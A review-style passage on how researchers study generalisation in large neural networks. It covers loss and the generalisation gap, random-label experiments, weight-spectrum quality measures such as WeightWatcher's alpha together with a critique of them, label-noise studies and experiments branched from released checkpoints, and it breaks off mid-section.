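# Methods for studying generalisation in large pretrained neural networks

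## What generalisation means for a large network and what can be observed

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data not used in its training. Most current work on generalisation concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. All later training, such as fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning, is called post-training.

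Researchers have no agreed explanation of why large networks generalise as well as they do, so they rely heavily on measurement. Some analyse models that others have released, some train many small models under controlled conditions, and some study the records of training runs. Much of the difficulty lies in two kinds of inference that often fail: extending findings from small models to large ones, and drawing conclusions by comparing models that different developers built in different ways.

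### Loss, perplexity and the generalisation gap

A loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Training loss is the average loss over the training data, and held-out loss is the average over data kept out of training. Held-out loss estimates the "true risk", which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as the probability that a classifier mislabels a randomly picked example. This definition assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

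For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, the mean negative log probability of the true next token. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to token x_t after all the tokens before it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the training objective in this form, averaged over all sequences in the training set.

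Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their mean, 1.386, is the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four tokens. A language model's held-out loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

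With logarithms to base 2, the same loss is 2 bits per token, or 6 bits for the whole text. Developers split text into tokens differently, and the per-token loss depends on the split. If another model split this text into four tokens and had the same total loss of 6 bits, its loss would be 1.5 bits per token and its perplexity about 2.8, although it predicted the text no better. Some researchers avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports all its losses in bits per byte.

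The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the gap is also called "generalization error" or "excess risk", terms that other writers use for different quantities. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) expresses test error as training error plus the gap.

A model can therefore have a small gap and still be poor. A classifier that ignores its input and always names the same one of ten equally common classes will be wrong on 90% of both the training data and new data, so its gap is zero. For the same reason, predicting the gap is a different task from predicting test performance. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a perfect ranking of gaps may not be enough to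 choose between two models. For example, model A might have a training error of 30% and a gap of 2 points, and model B a training error of 10% and a gap of 8 points. B has the larger gap but the lower test error, 18% against 32%. If B's gap were 25 points instead, the training errors and the ranking of the gaps would be unchanged, but B's test error would be 35% and A would be the better model. Among the translation models that Yang and colleagues trained, ranking by the gap often reversed the ranking by test error.

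When every model being compared has zero training error, the generalisation gap equals the test error, so predicting one is the same as predicting the other. Much of the earlier literature studied models close to this condition. For example, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) presents a way to predict the difference between training and test accuracy from the training data and the network's parameters, for networks whose training loss is usually very small.

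Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, often through a random split of one collection. Distribution shift occurs when a model meets data from a different source, such as medical notes after training on news articles. Low held-out loss does not guarantee good performance under such a shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, cites several studies in which models with near-perfect scores on random splits failed drastically on tests of other forms of generalisation. Even without a shift, a score from a single split is only an estimate. *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) points out that the score depends on which examples happened to fall into the training and test sets.

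### Why the question became empirical

Classical statistical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and true risk using the capacity of a model class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability training error is close to true risk for every model in the class at once, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

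Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this reasoning could account for the success of deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They didn't change the images, the architecture or the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses and training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step). An Inception-type network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was between 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories,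 a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

This left the classical bounds uninformative. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well, on average, the best-fitting model in a class can match random labels of plus or minus one. If networks can match such labels almost perfectly, the measure is near its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any test error. The bound also could not distinguish the two Inception networks, since both belong to the same class. Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques for reducing overfitting such as weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero), did not explain the networks' generalisation either. It raised test accuracy by at most a few points in the Inception runs, and networks without it still generalised.

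How much theory the result overturned is a matter of dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that older bounds of another kind cover these networks perfectly well. In the simplest of them, someone assigns each possible model h a prior weight P(h) without looking at the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(\delta\,P(h)\right)}{2n}},$$

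where R is the expected loss on new data, R̂ the training loss, Δ the range of the loss and n the number of examples. If the prior favours models that compress into small files, a huge network can still earn a useful guarantee, provided that training happens to end in a compressible one. The random-label case fits in easily. A network that reproduces random labels over ten classes must contain about 3.3 bits for each example, which makes the square root at least 1.07 whatever the sample size, so the bound is empty for that network. For a compressible network with true labels it need not be, and Wilson cites non-vacuous bounds of this type for language models.

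Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, and that no comparable theorem connects it to properties of a single network, such as a low norm. The bound above does hold for single models, but it holds for any prior, and it does not imply that training on real data will produce a network to which the prior assigns high probability. Finding out whether it does requires examining trained networks.

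### Near-zero training error and single-pass training

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the same images many times, until no training error remained. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that language models, by contrast, are often under-parameterised, with too little capacity to fit all their data, and do not reach zero loss.

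Xiao compares an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with language models trained on C4, a large collection of web text. For the image network, the training and test curves ran together at first and then separated as the training error fell to zero. For the language models, the two curves stayed together throughout, even as model size grew by a factor of 500 and compute by a factor of 250,000. This is because each batch of text in a single pass is new to the model when it makes its predictions, so the training loss is close to a measurement on unseen data. Under these conditions there is hardly a gap to explain, and the loss itself is the interesting quantity. Researchers describe how it falls with model size and data using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many runs.

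Language models can still have a generalisation gap, because developers increasingly repeat their best text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to seven copies of the highest-quality web pages. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a first training stage of four epochs, or complete passes, over about 570 billion unique tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the best sources for several epochs and leaving out large pools of medium-quality text.

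Repeating training data a few times seems to do little harm. Chai and Xiong estimated that a token in a second epoch is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when the training budget was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With many more epochs, the gap between training and held-out loss returns. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small language models on 10 to 100 million unique tokens. Held-out loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling.

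Regularisation matters again when training repeats data. On 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues reduced the held-out loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and retuned settings. In Xiao's single-pass runs, by contrast, adding a standard penalty on large weights reduced the loss only from 2.980 to 2.975. A finding about regularisation from one regime is therefore weak evidence about the other. All the repetition experiments above used models far smaller than the leading systems, so their exact epoch counts should not be assumed to hold for those systems.

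### What a researcher can see and what a researcher can change

A finished model is the easiest thing to study, but how much of it researchers can inspect varies. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's interface, from open-weight models, whose final weights are public, and open-source models, whose developers also publish the data and the training recipe. With a closed model, a researcher can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. With the weights, a researcher can also compute losses on any text, examine every layer, alter weights or train the model further. Nobody can change how the model was originally trained, and outsiders often do not know how it was done. Post-training may also have altered the only available version. For example, Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely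 used open-weight model, has no released base model.

A controlled population is a set of models that researchers train themselves so that only chosen factors differ. For example, in their translation study, Yang, Theisen and colleagues combined five amounts of training data with eight learning rates and five network widths, then repeated this with five depths in place of the widths. The two grids overlap, so the total was 360 networks. Researchers can see everything about such models and set every hyperparameter. They can also measure how much results differ by chance by varying the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Xu and colleagues used five seeds at each model size for this reason.

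Large models are expensive to train. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors to produce one model of 32 billion parameters, and they estimate the cost at $2.75 million. To choose their data mixture, they instead trained many models of 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size. This leaves open whether the small models are a reliable guide to the large one.

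The record of a training run consists of logs, training curves (a measured quantity such as loss, plotted against training steps) and, ideally, a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training. Researchers can use this record to find when a change took place, which they can't determine from the final weights alone. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of training a network with 1.6 billion parameters, along with the full pretraining data and code. Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with a change, such as different data, and compare the outcome with the original run.

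Repeating a computation exactly on different hardware is difficult. The same seed yields different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. Computers also round after each addition, so hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order produces a slightly different sum. Donaghy and colleagues had to write their own library of operations to make each step repeatable across machines.

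### Observation, intervention and correlation

An observational study compares models as they are, while an intervention changes one factor, holds the others fixed and measures the result. The random-label experiment was an intervention in which only the labels differed, so the labels must account for the collapse in test accuracy. For their observational study, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) computed measures from the weights of hundreds of published models and compared these with the models' reported accuracies, without access to the training or test data. They liken the method to a meta-analysis in medicine.

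Observational studies can include models that no academic group could afford to train. Their weakness is confounders, which are factors that differ between the compared models and could explain the difference in outcome. If the better of two models also had more data and a longer training run, its weights may look different for any of these reasons. Published models from different companies differ in many such ways at once, and Wilson and colleagues remark that undisclosed training data limit comparisons across the leading laboratories.

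Researchers who train their own models can still reach misleading conclusions if they pool those models carelessly. When Yang, Theisen and colleagues included networks trained with very high learning rates, the overall trend between some of their measures and translation quality was the opposite of the trend within groups of similar networks, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Studies of both kinds usually report their results as correlations. R² is the share of the variation in test performance across models that a fitted line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of models that the measure and the test performance put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. R² is more relevant for judging how large a difference to expect, and Kendall's coefficient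 for only picking the better model. With very few models, either can show a strong correlation by chance. Martin and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation of −1.0 for a series of four image networks, but four models in random order would produce a coefficient of 1 or −1 one time in twelve.

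## Judging released models from their weights

Developers often publish a model's weights without its training data. Martin and colleagues asked whether they could judge such a model's quality from its weights alone. They used heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that Martin and Mahoney developed from measurements on trained networks. According to the theory, training itself restrains a network's weights, even without an added penalty, which leaves a recognisable pattern in each layer. The open-source program WeightWatcher measures this pattern.

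### The argument for studying models in use

Martin and colleagues argue from the position of the user. They expect machine learning to divide into separate trades, with some groups gathering data, others building models and others using them. The users will then not know the training data, loss function or hyperparameters. This fairly describes many released models, but anyone who has the weights can still test the model on their own examples. Measures that need no data are therefore most valuable where testing is slow, costly or risky. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) gives the examples of search relevance, ad-click prediction and quantitative trading, where a firm may have several promising candidates and testing them all would be expensive. In the original study, Martin and colleagues chose to work without data and did not try to reproduce the published accuracies.

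They also argue that training and test curves reveal little. The curves don't show how much effort went into tuning hyperparameters, and they typically do not correlate with robustness, fairness or interpretability. Some applications have no obvious test. For a chatbot, perplexity is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that sorts customers into clusters has no correct answers to match. These limits are real, but the study does not show that measures computed from weights overcome them. It mainly compares those measures with reported test accuracy, and it includes no measurements of robustness or fairness. If test accuracy is a poor guide to quality, agreement with it is weak evidence that a new measure is good.

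The remaining premise is that the weights carry a usable signal. After training, a network's outputs depend only on its input, architecture and weights, so whatever it has learned must be in the weights. Only comparisons with measured performance can show whether a single number per layer can capture that information.

Martin and colleagues prefer large published models to small experimental ones because they think findings from small models may not carry over to the best systems. However, developers mostly publish their successes. Across nearly 10,000 weight matrices from published networks, they found that the exponent α, which describes how heavy the pattern's tail is, lay between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of cases and below 2 in another 10–20%. Unpublished failures may have similar values, so without a similar count for them, this result can't show that a low α goes with success. Selection can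 also hide evidence for the theory, since correlations tend to weaken when all the models are about equally good. Martin and colleagues address the selection problem mainly by examining two published models they consider flawed.

### From a weight matrix to a score

The weights of one layer form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. (If it is smaller, the program swaps rows and columns.) WeightWatcher forms the correlation matrix

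$$X = \frac{1}{N}W^{T}W$$

and computes its M eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer stretches vectors that point in one particular direction.

In a large matrix of independent random numbers with variance σ², the eigenvalues have a sharp upper limit at σ²(1 + √(M/N))². With a variance of 1 and four times as many rows as columns, the limit is 2.25. The weights of an untrained network look much like this. After training, some eigenvalues usually lie far above the limit and form a long tail, which often resembles a power law:

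$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

Here ρ is the density of eigenvalues at size λ. If α is 2, doubling λ reduces the density to a quarter, and if α is 4, to a sixteenth. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. Martin and colleagues interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has captured correlations in the data at many scales, although they concede that "scale" is less well defined for images and text than for physical systems. They mention several mechanisms that could produce such tails but do not commit to any.

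To estimate α, the program takes the largest eigenvalue as λmax and tries different starting points λmin for the tail. For each one, it finds the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most likely. It then keeps the starting point with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The estimate works well for exponents between 2 and 4 and is less precise outside that range. Yang and colleagues warn that other distributions, such as the lognormal, can look like a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, just as a power law does. They advise against using α when the fit is poor, which in their experience typically happens when α exceeds 4.

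The main score for a whole network is the weighted alpha, an average over its L weight matrices:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}.$$

The logarithm makes layers with larger weights count more. Martin and colleagues mostly calculated it from the weights without dividing by N. This shifts the score but not α, which stays the same when all eigenvalues are multiplied by the same factor. A lower score should mean a better model. They compared the score with the plain average of α over layers and with two older measures of the size of the weights, the Frobenius norm (based on the sum of the eigenvalues) and the spectral norm (based on the largest one).

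### Results for image networks

The most detailed results concern VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three image classifier designs, each available in several sizes. Martin and colleagues added a series of 19 ResNets from another collection, which they call ResNet-1K. The table shows R² for a straight-line fit to test error, with Kendall's coefficient in brackets. The coefficients are negative because lower values went with higher accuracy.

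| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 (−0.79) | 0.98 (−0.93) | 0.92 (−0.93) |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 (−1.0) | 0.90 (−1.0) | 0.96 (−1.0) |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 (−0.79) | 0.74 (−0.79) | 0.89 (−0.89) |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 (−1.0) | 0.99 (−1.0) | 0.98 (−1.0) |

(Martin and colleagues give the number of VGG models as six in their own table but name eight in the accompanying plot. The coefficient of −0.93 fits eight models with one of the 28 pairs in the wrong order.)

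All three measures do well, including the norms, which do not involve α. The weighted alpha has the highest R² for the two ResNet series and the spectral norm for the other two. However, the better models within a series are usually also bigger. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, which documents the library that supplied most of these networks, lists parameter counts alongside accuracies. Ranking the five ResNets by number of parameters, from 11.7 to 60.2 million, also puts them in order of accuracy, and the same is true of the four DenseNets. The perfect coefficients in the table therefore do not show that anything beyond the size of the network can be learned from the weights.

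Comparisons between different architectures are even harder to interpret. Martin and colleagues found that α stayed near 2 through most of the deepest ResNet, rose from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers of VGG, and varied erratically in DenseNet, reaching about 8. They suggest that DenseNet has too many connections and many poorly optimised layers. But according to PyTorch, DenseNet-161 is more accurate than VGG-19 (77.1% compared with 72.4%) and has far fewer parameters (28.7 million compared with 143.7 million). Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

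They also ran a broader analysis, with 27 combinations of architecture and dataset in the final tables. Their printed summary is unusable because it gives mean R² values of about 3.9, and R² cannot exceed 1. The 27 separate values in their supplement average 0.68 for the weighted alpha, 0.66 for the Frobenius norm and 0.59 for the spectral norm. The weighted alpha beat the Frobenius norm in 17 of the 27 cases. This advantage is small and varies widely. For ShuffleNet, a compact image classifier, R² was 0.80 with the weighted alpha and 0.06 with the spectral norm. For ResNets trained on a collection of bird photographs, it was 0.08 with the weighted alpha and 0.94 with the Frobenius norm. For a set of 12 VGG networks from the other collection, R² for the weighted alpha was 0.27, compared with 0.92 in the table above.

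This analysis was also selective. Martin and colleagues removed two EfficientNet models after inspecting the plots, and dropped a series of ResNeXt models because it was the only one that showed no trend with the norms. They restricted the summary to series with a positive correlation between the measures and test error. The averages above therefore probably make all the measures look somewhat better than they are.

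Martin and colleagues compare the ResNet and ResNet-1K series to see how the measures depend on dataset size, but the comparison appears to rest on a mistake about training data. They describe the first series as trained on the full ImageNet collection and the second on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. They note in their code repository that the first series came from the torchvision library. According to the library's documentation, the deprecated option for loading a pretrained ResNet-50 supplies weights labelled "IMAGENET1K_V1". The accuracies listed under that label match the error rates in an older version of the PyTorch documentation, such as 30.24% for ResNet-18, so the weights probably haven't changed since then. Both series were therefore almost certainly trained on the same 1,000 categories. The lower R² for ResNet-1K is not evidence about the effect of dataset size, since the two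 series differ in other ways, including the number of models and their source. The correlations within each series are unaffected.

### Two models presumed to be flawed

The first suspect model is a ResNet20 for the CIFAR-10 images. Intel's Distiller package includes versions from before and after a compression procedure, which Martin and colleagues call distillation. The reported accuracy fell from 91.45% to 91.02%. The original had larger spectral norms than the compressed version, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller norms meant better models. Its average α was lower, as the theory predicts. Martin and colleagues conclude that compression may damage a network in a way that makes norms, but not α, misleading.

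This evidence is weak. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so it is not certain which version is better. The layer-by-layer results are also mixed. Two layers of the original had exponents well above 6, a sign of poor training according to the theory, and the compressed version had none. Martin and colleagues conclude that compression improved those layers. They also describe the problem inconsistently, first as unexpectedly small norms in several layers and later as a spurious increase in the norms of two. No measurement of the network's behaviour confirms any damage.

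The other case compares GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Martin and colleagues regard GPT as poorly trained. They say, without citing a source, that OpenAI released a version trained on deficient data because it feared misuse. They use GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers, as the well-trained counterpart. A lower weighted alpha should mean a better model. The score was 7.01 for GPT, 9.62 for GPT-2 small, and 9.74, 7.67 and 7.17 for the medium, large and extra-large versions of GPT-2, so GPT is the best of the five by this measure.

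Martin and colleagues attribute the reversal to what they call scale collapse. Some layers of GPT have unusually small weights, so their λmax is small and lowers the score. The exponents behave as the theory predicts. They reach 12 in GPT but do not exceed about 6 in GPT-2 small, where the average is also lower. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend the weighted alpha for comparing well-trained models and the plain average for spotting bad ones, but a user must then know whether a model is well trained before choosing a measure. The plain average is also of little use for comparing the better models, as it was 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for extra-large.

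Even the difference between GPT and GPT-2 small has more than one possible explanation. Martin and colleagues report that GPT has a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens and can take in 512 at a time, while GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 and can take in 1,024. Any other change OpenAI made to its training recipe between the two models would also be a confounder. With only one model on each side, nobody can separate these factors from data quality.

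### The same function with a different score

A small example isolates the dependence on scale. Take a network with two weight layers and a ReLU between them, which is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer has an α of 2.5 and a λmax of 10, whose base-10 logarithm is 1. The second has an α of 4 and a λmax of about 3.16, whose logarithm is 0.5. The weighted alpha is

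$$\frac{2.5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5}{2} = 2.25.$$

Now multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the second layer's weights by 10. A ReLU with ten times the input gives ten times the output, so the two changes cancel, and the network produces exactly the same output as before for every input. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the weights, so the logarithms of λmax become 3 and −1.5. The score is now

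$$\frac{2.5 \times 3 + 4 \times (-1.5)}{2} = 0.75.$$

By the theory's standard, the network has improved greatly, although its function is unchanged. A factor of 1,000 would bring the score down to −2.25. The average α stays at 3.25, and the average logarithm of λmax stays at 0.75 because one layer gains what the other loses. The score changes only because it multiplies these equal and opposite shifts by different exponents.

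The example shows that the weighted alpha partly measures how a developer's recipe distributes the size of the weights among the layers. It does not refute the correlations among VGGs or ResNets, because ordinary training does not rescale layers in this arbitrary way. Models from a single recipe probably have similar distributions, but models from different developers may not, because initial weights, weight decay and normalisation all affect the distribution. Many networks use batch normalisation, which adjusts a layer's outputs to a standard spread. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 changes the norms as well as the weighted alpha, but has almost no effect on the function, even without a compensating change elsewhere.

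The plain average of α is safer, but rescaling can still change it. If one scales up the incoming weights of a single ReLU unit rather than a whole layer, and scales down its outgoing weights to match, the network's function stays the same. The eigenvalues no longer change by a common factor, however, so the fitted exponents will generally change.

### Downloaded language models

Yang and colleagues applied the method to language models on a larger scale. They trained 360 translation models and downloaded 51 Transformers from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They distinguished measures of scale, such as norms, from measures of the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, such as α.

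Yang and colleagues assumed that the larger models in each family were better, without comparing the downloaded models on a common test, and checked whether each measure ranked them accordingly. Shape measures did better than scale measures on the whole, but they report that "none show a particularly strong rank correlation". Even a strong correlation would have proved little, because if size defines quality, counting parameters gives a perfect ranking.

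Two shape measures disagreed on a set of 24 small BERT models with six depths and four widths. Both come from fitting the eigenvalues with a power law with an exponential factor that cuts off the tail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the fitted curve and the observed eigenvalues correctly ranked wider and deeper models as better. The rate of the exponential cut-off also ranked wider models as better, but it wrongly ranked shallower models above deeper ones.

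The best curve seems to depend on how thoroughly a model has been trained. A plain power law worked better than one with a cut-off on the downloaded models, but Yang and colleagues found the version with a cut-off more robust for translation models with poorly chosen hyperparameters. They suggest that the downloaded models had seen far more data and so came closer to a true power law.

They also found that α and related metrics ranked translation models correctly when the comparison included only models with the best hyperparameters for a given amount of data. Including badly tuned models could reverse the trend, as Martin and Mahoney had also reported for contest entries. Yang and colleagues reply that the theory is meant for state-of-the-art models. The release of only successful models therefore helps the method when it is used to rank good models, but is a serious limitation when it is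 used to detect bad ones, which is the use that Martin and colleagues emphasise for α.

### Theories of why the tail should matter

The strength of this correlation is uncertain, but an explanation would make it more convincing, and two groups have proposed explanations. Martin and Hinrichs derive theirs, SETOL (a semi-empirical theory of learning), from statistical physics. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the derivation. Martin and Hinrichs first approximate a network's accuracy as a product of contributions from its layers. They then treat a layer's trained weights as a "teacher" and average over all the "student" matrices that could reproduce the teacher's outputs. In the limit of very large matrices, this gives a formula for the layer's contribution that depends only on its eigenvalues. In an ideal layer, the eigenvalues in the important part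 of the tail multiply to 1 after rescaling, and they associate this condition with an α of 2.

They tested the theory's assumptions on a three-layer network and report excellent agreement. They also found that the product condition and α agreed well in large published models. This supports a link between two properties of the weights, but is not in itself evidence that either predicts accuracy. The derivation also relies on approximations that may not hold in real networks, and Martin describes the claim that the best value of α is about 2 as empirical, with theoretical arguments in its favour.

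Martin and colleagues first expected smaller exponents to mean better models. With SETOL, Martin now places the optimum near 2 and regards lower values as a sign of overfitting, because a few very large eigenvalues then dominate the layer. Users of WeightWatcher have adopted similar ranges. For example, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats values from 2 to 4 as healthy, lower values as a sign of overfitting and higher values as a sign of too little training. An average over layers is a poor test of this newer claim, because two layers with exponents of 1 and 3 average 2 even though the first would count as badly overfitted.

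Wilson and colleagues judge a network statistically by its features, the list of numbers that its last layer receives for each input. They consider the probability of the training targets given these features, averaged over all possible last-layer weights. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, and a lower value indicates better features. Calculating it normally requires the training data, but they show that under certain assumptions the last layer's weights are enough, apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same dataset.

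With the most favourable setting of its one free parameter, their measure has a simple form:

$$\mathcal{F} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

For two eigenvalues of 10, the means are equal and the second term is zero. For eigenvalues of 1 and 100, the means are 50.5 and 10, and the term is about 0.81. Multiplying all the weights in the layer by a constant makes no difference, so the measure avoids the problem in the two-layer example.

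The free energy is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal and there is no tail, which fits less neatly with the idea that heavy tails are good. Wilson and colleagues address this by modelling the eigenvalues of trained networks with a family of distributions that has two parameters, κ and β. The tail becomes heavier when κ rises or β falls. They prove that for a given κ there is a best ratio of κ to β, so the tail can be too heavy as well as too light. With the ratio at its best value, increasing κ lowers the free energy further. But β must then rise too, and a higher β makes the tail lighter, so the theorem does not imply that heavier tails are always better.

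The derivation assumes regression with a squared-error loss, and a network that has more features than outputs and fits its training targets exactly with the smallest possible last-layer weights. Language models do not reach zero loss, and they usually have more outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, than features. For that situation Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula, which they say does not directly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the formula works on language models, so this has to be tested empirically.

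For image networks from torchvision, the free energy had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across architectures. It did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for models with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the last layer. The older measures based on α did just as poorly on those models. For six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the free energy's correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, its correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.77.

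Six models are too few to support Wilson and colleagues' claim that this is strong evidence. If the order of six models were random, a correlation at least as strong as −0.66, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.77 about 10% of the time. The models in each series also differ greatly in size, so many other quantities that change with size would correlate with accuracy.

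The free energy also followed test error closely during training, with correlations above 0.92 for an image network and for two Pythia models. For the image network, however, Wilson and colleagues set the free parameter using the point in training when test error was lowest, so the measure still depended on test data. When they instead recalculated the parameter from the weights at each epoch, the correlation was poor.

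### Label noise and hyperparameters

None of these studies of published models can change one cause of quality while holding the others fixed. Loftus did this with small networks in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), and the two experiments gave very different results.

In the first, Loftus trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. There were 21 noise levels, from 0% to 100%, with three seeds at each. The architecture and hyperparameters stayed the same. Loftus then used the α of one middle layer to predict test accuracy, each time fitting a line to 20 noise levels and predicting the one left out. This gave an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best of the norms.

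The eigenvalues suggest why label noise raises α. In the first layer, 6.4% of them lay above the limit for a random matrix after training on correct labels, compared with 76% after training on fully random labels. A few directions can capture the structure shared by ten classes of digits, but the network has to memorise each random label separately. This spreads the changes over many directions, which makes the tail lighter and raises α. After calibration on artificial noise, the method also worked on CIFAR-10 images labelled by people, estimating a label error rate of about 9% to within 3 percentage points and one of about 40% to within 9.

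In the second experiment, Loftus kept the labels clean and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 combinations, again with three seeds each. R² for α fell to 0.167. It was slightly higher for the overall size of the weights, at 0.219, and no measure reached 0.25.

The range of outcomes explains part of the contrast. Random labels reduce accuracy to chance, while all 180 combinations scored between 91.1% and 98.6%, which leaves much less variation to predict. But Loftus reports the same negative result on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%, so the narrow range cannot be the whole explanation. The positive result also needs some caution, because the most informative layer differed between architectures, and for a ResNet-18 the best predictor was another property of the eigenvalues rather than α. A user with an unfamiliar model would therefore not know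 which layer or measure to trust.

All of Loftus's networks are tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the contrast holds for large language models. If it does, α should work better for detecting corrupted training data than for ranking models trained on the same clean data with different settings. Models in a published series often share their data and differ mainly in size, so they more closely resemble those in the second experiment, where α predicted little.

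## Experimenting on a released checkpoint

Loftus had to train small networks from scratch to separate label noise from hyperparameters. Few groups can afford to do this with a full-scale model, but they can start an experiment from an existing one. They copy its weights, train each copy further with one thing changed, and compare the results. Since the copies are identical up to that point, any later difference must come from the change or from chance. Researchers can therefore make causal claims about large models without pretraining them again.

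Claims from experiments on a released checkpoint apply to that one starting point. The copies being compared all share the same architecture and earlier training, which is often undisclosed, so comparing them cannot show how much either contributed to the results.

### Continuing the training with different data

When researchers resume pretraining from a checkpoint and train each branch on different data, they usually keep one branch on the original data as a control, because further training changes a model even if the data stays the same. Some releases, such as Pythia and OLMo, include intermediate checkpoints, so a branch can also start partway through pretraining.

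Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used branches to measure how quickly a model acquires a skill that its developer has tried to withhold. They trained the source models themselves, with up to 7 billion parameters, on chess, Othello, molecular strings, nested brackets and web text. In this first stage, the loss excluded the skill's tokens, so the models read them but were not trained to predict them. In chess, the skill was replying to check, which comes up in about 7% of positions.

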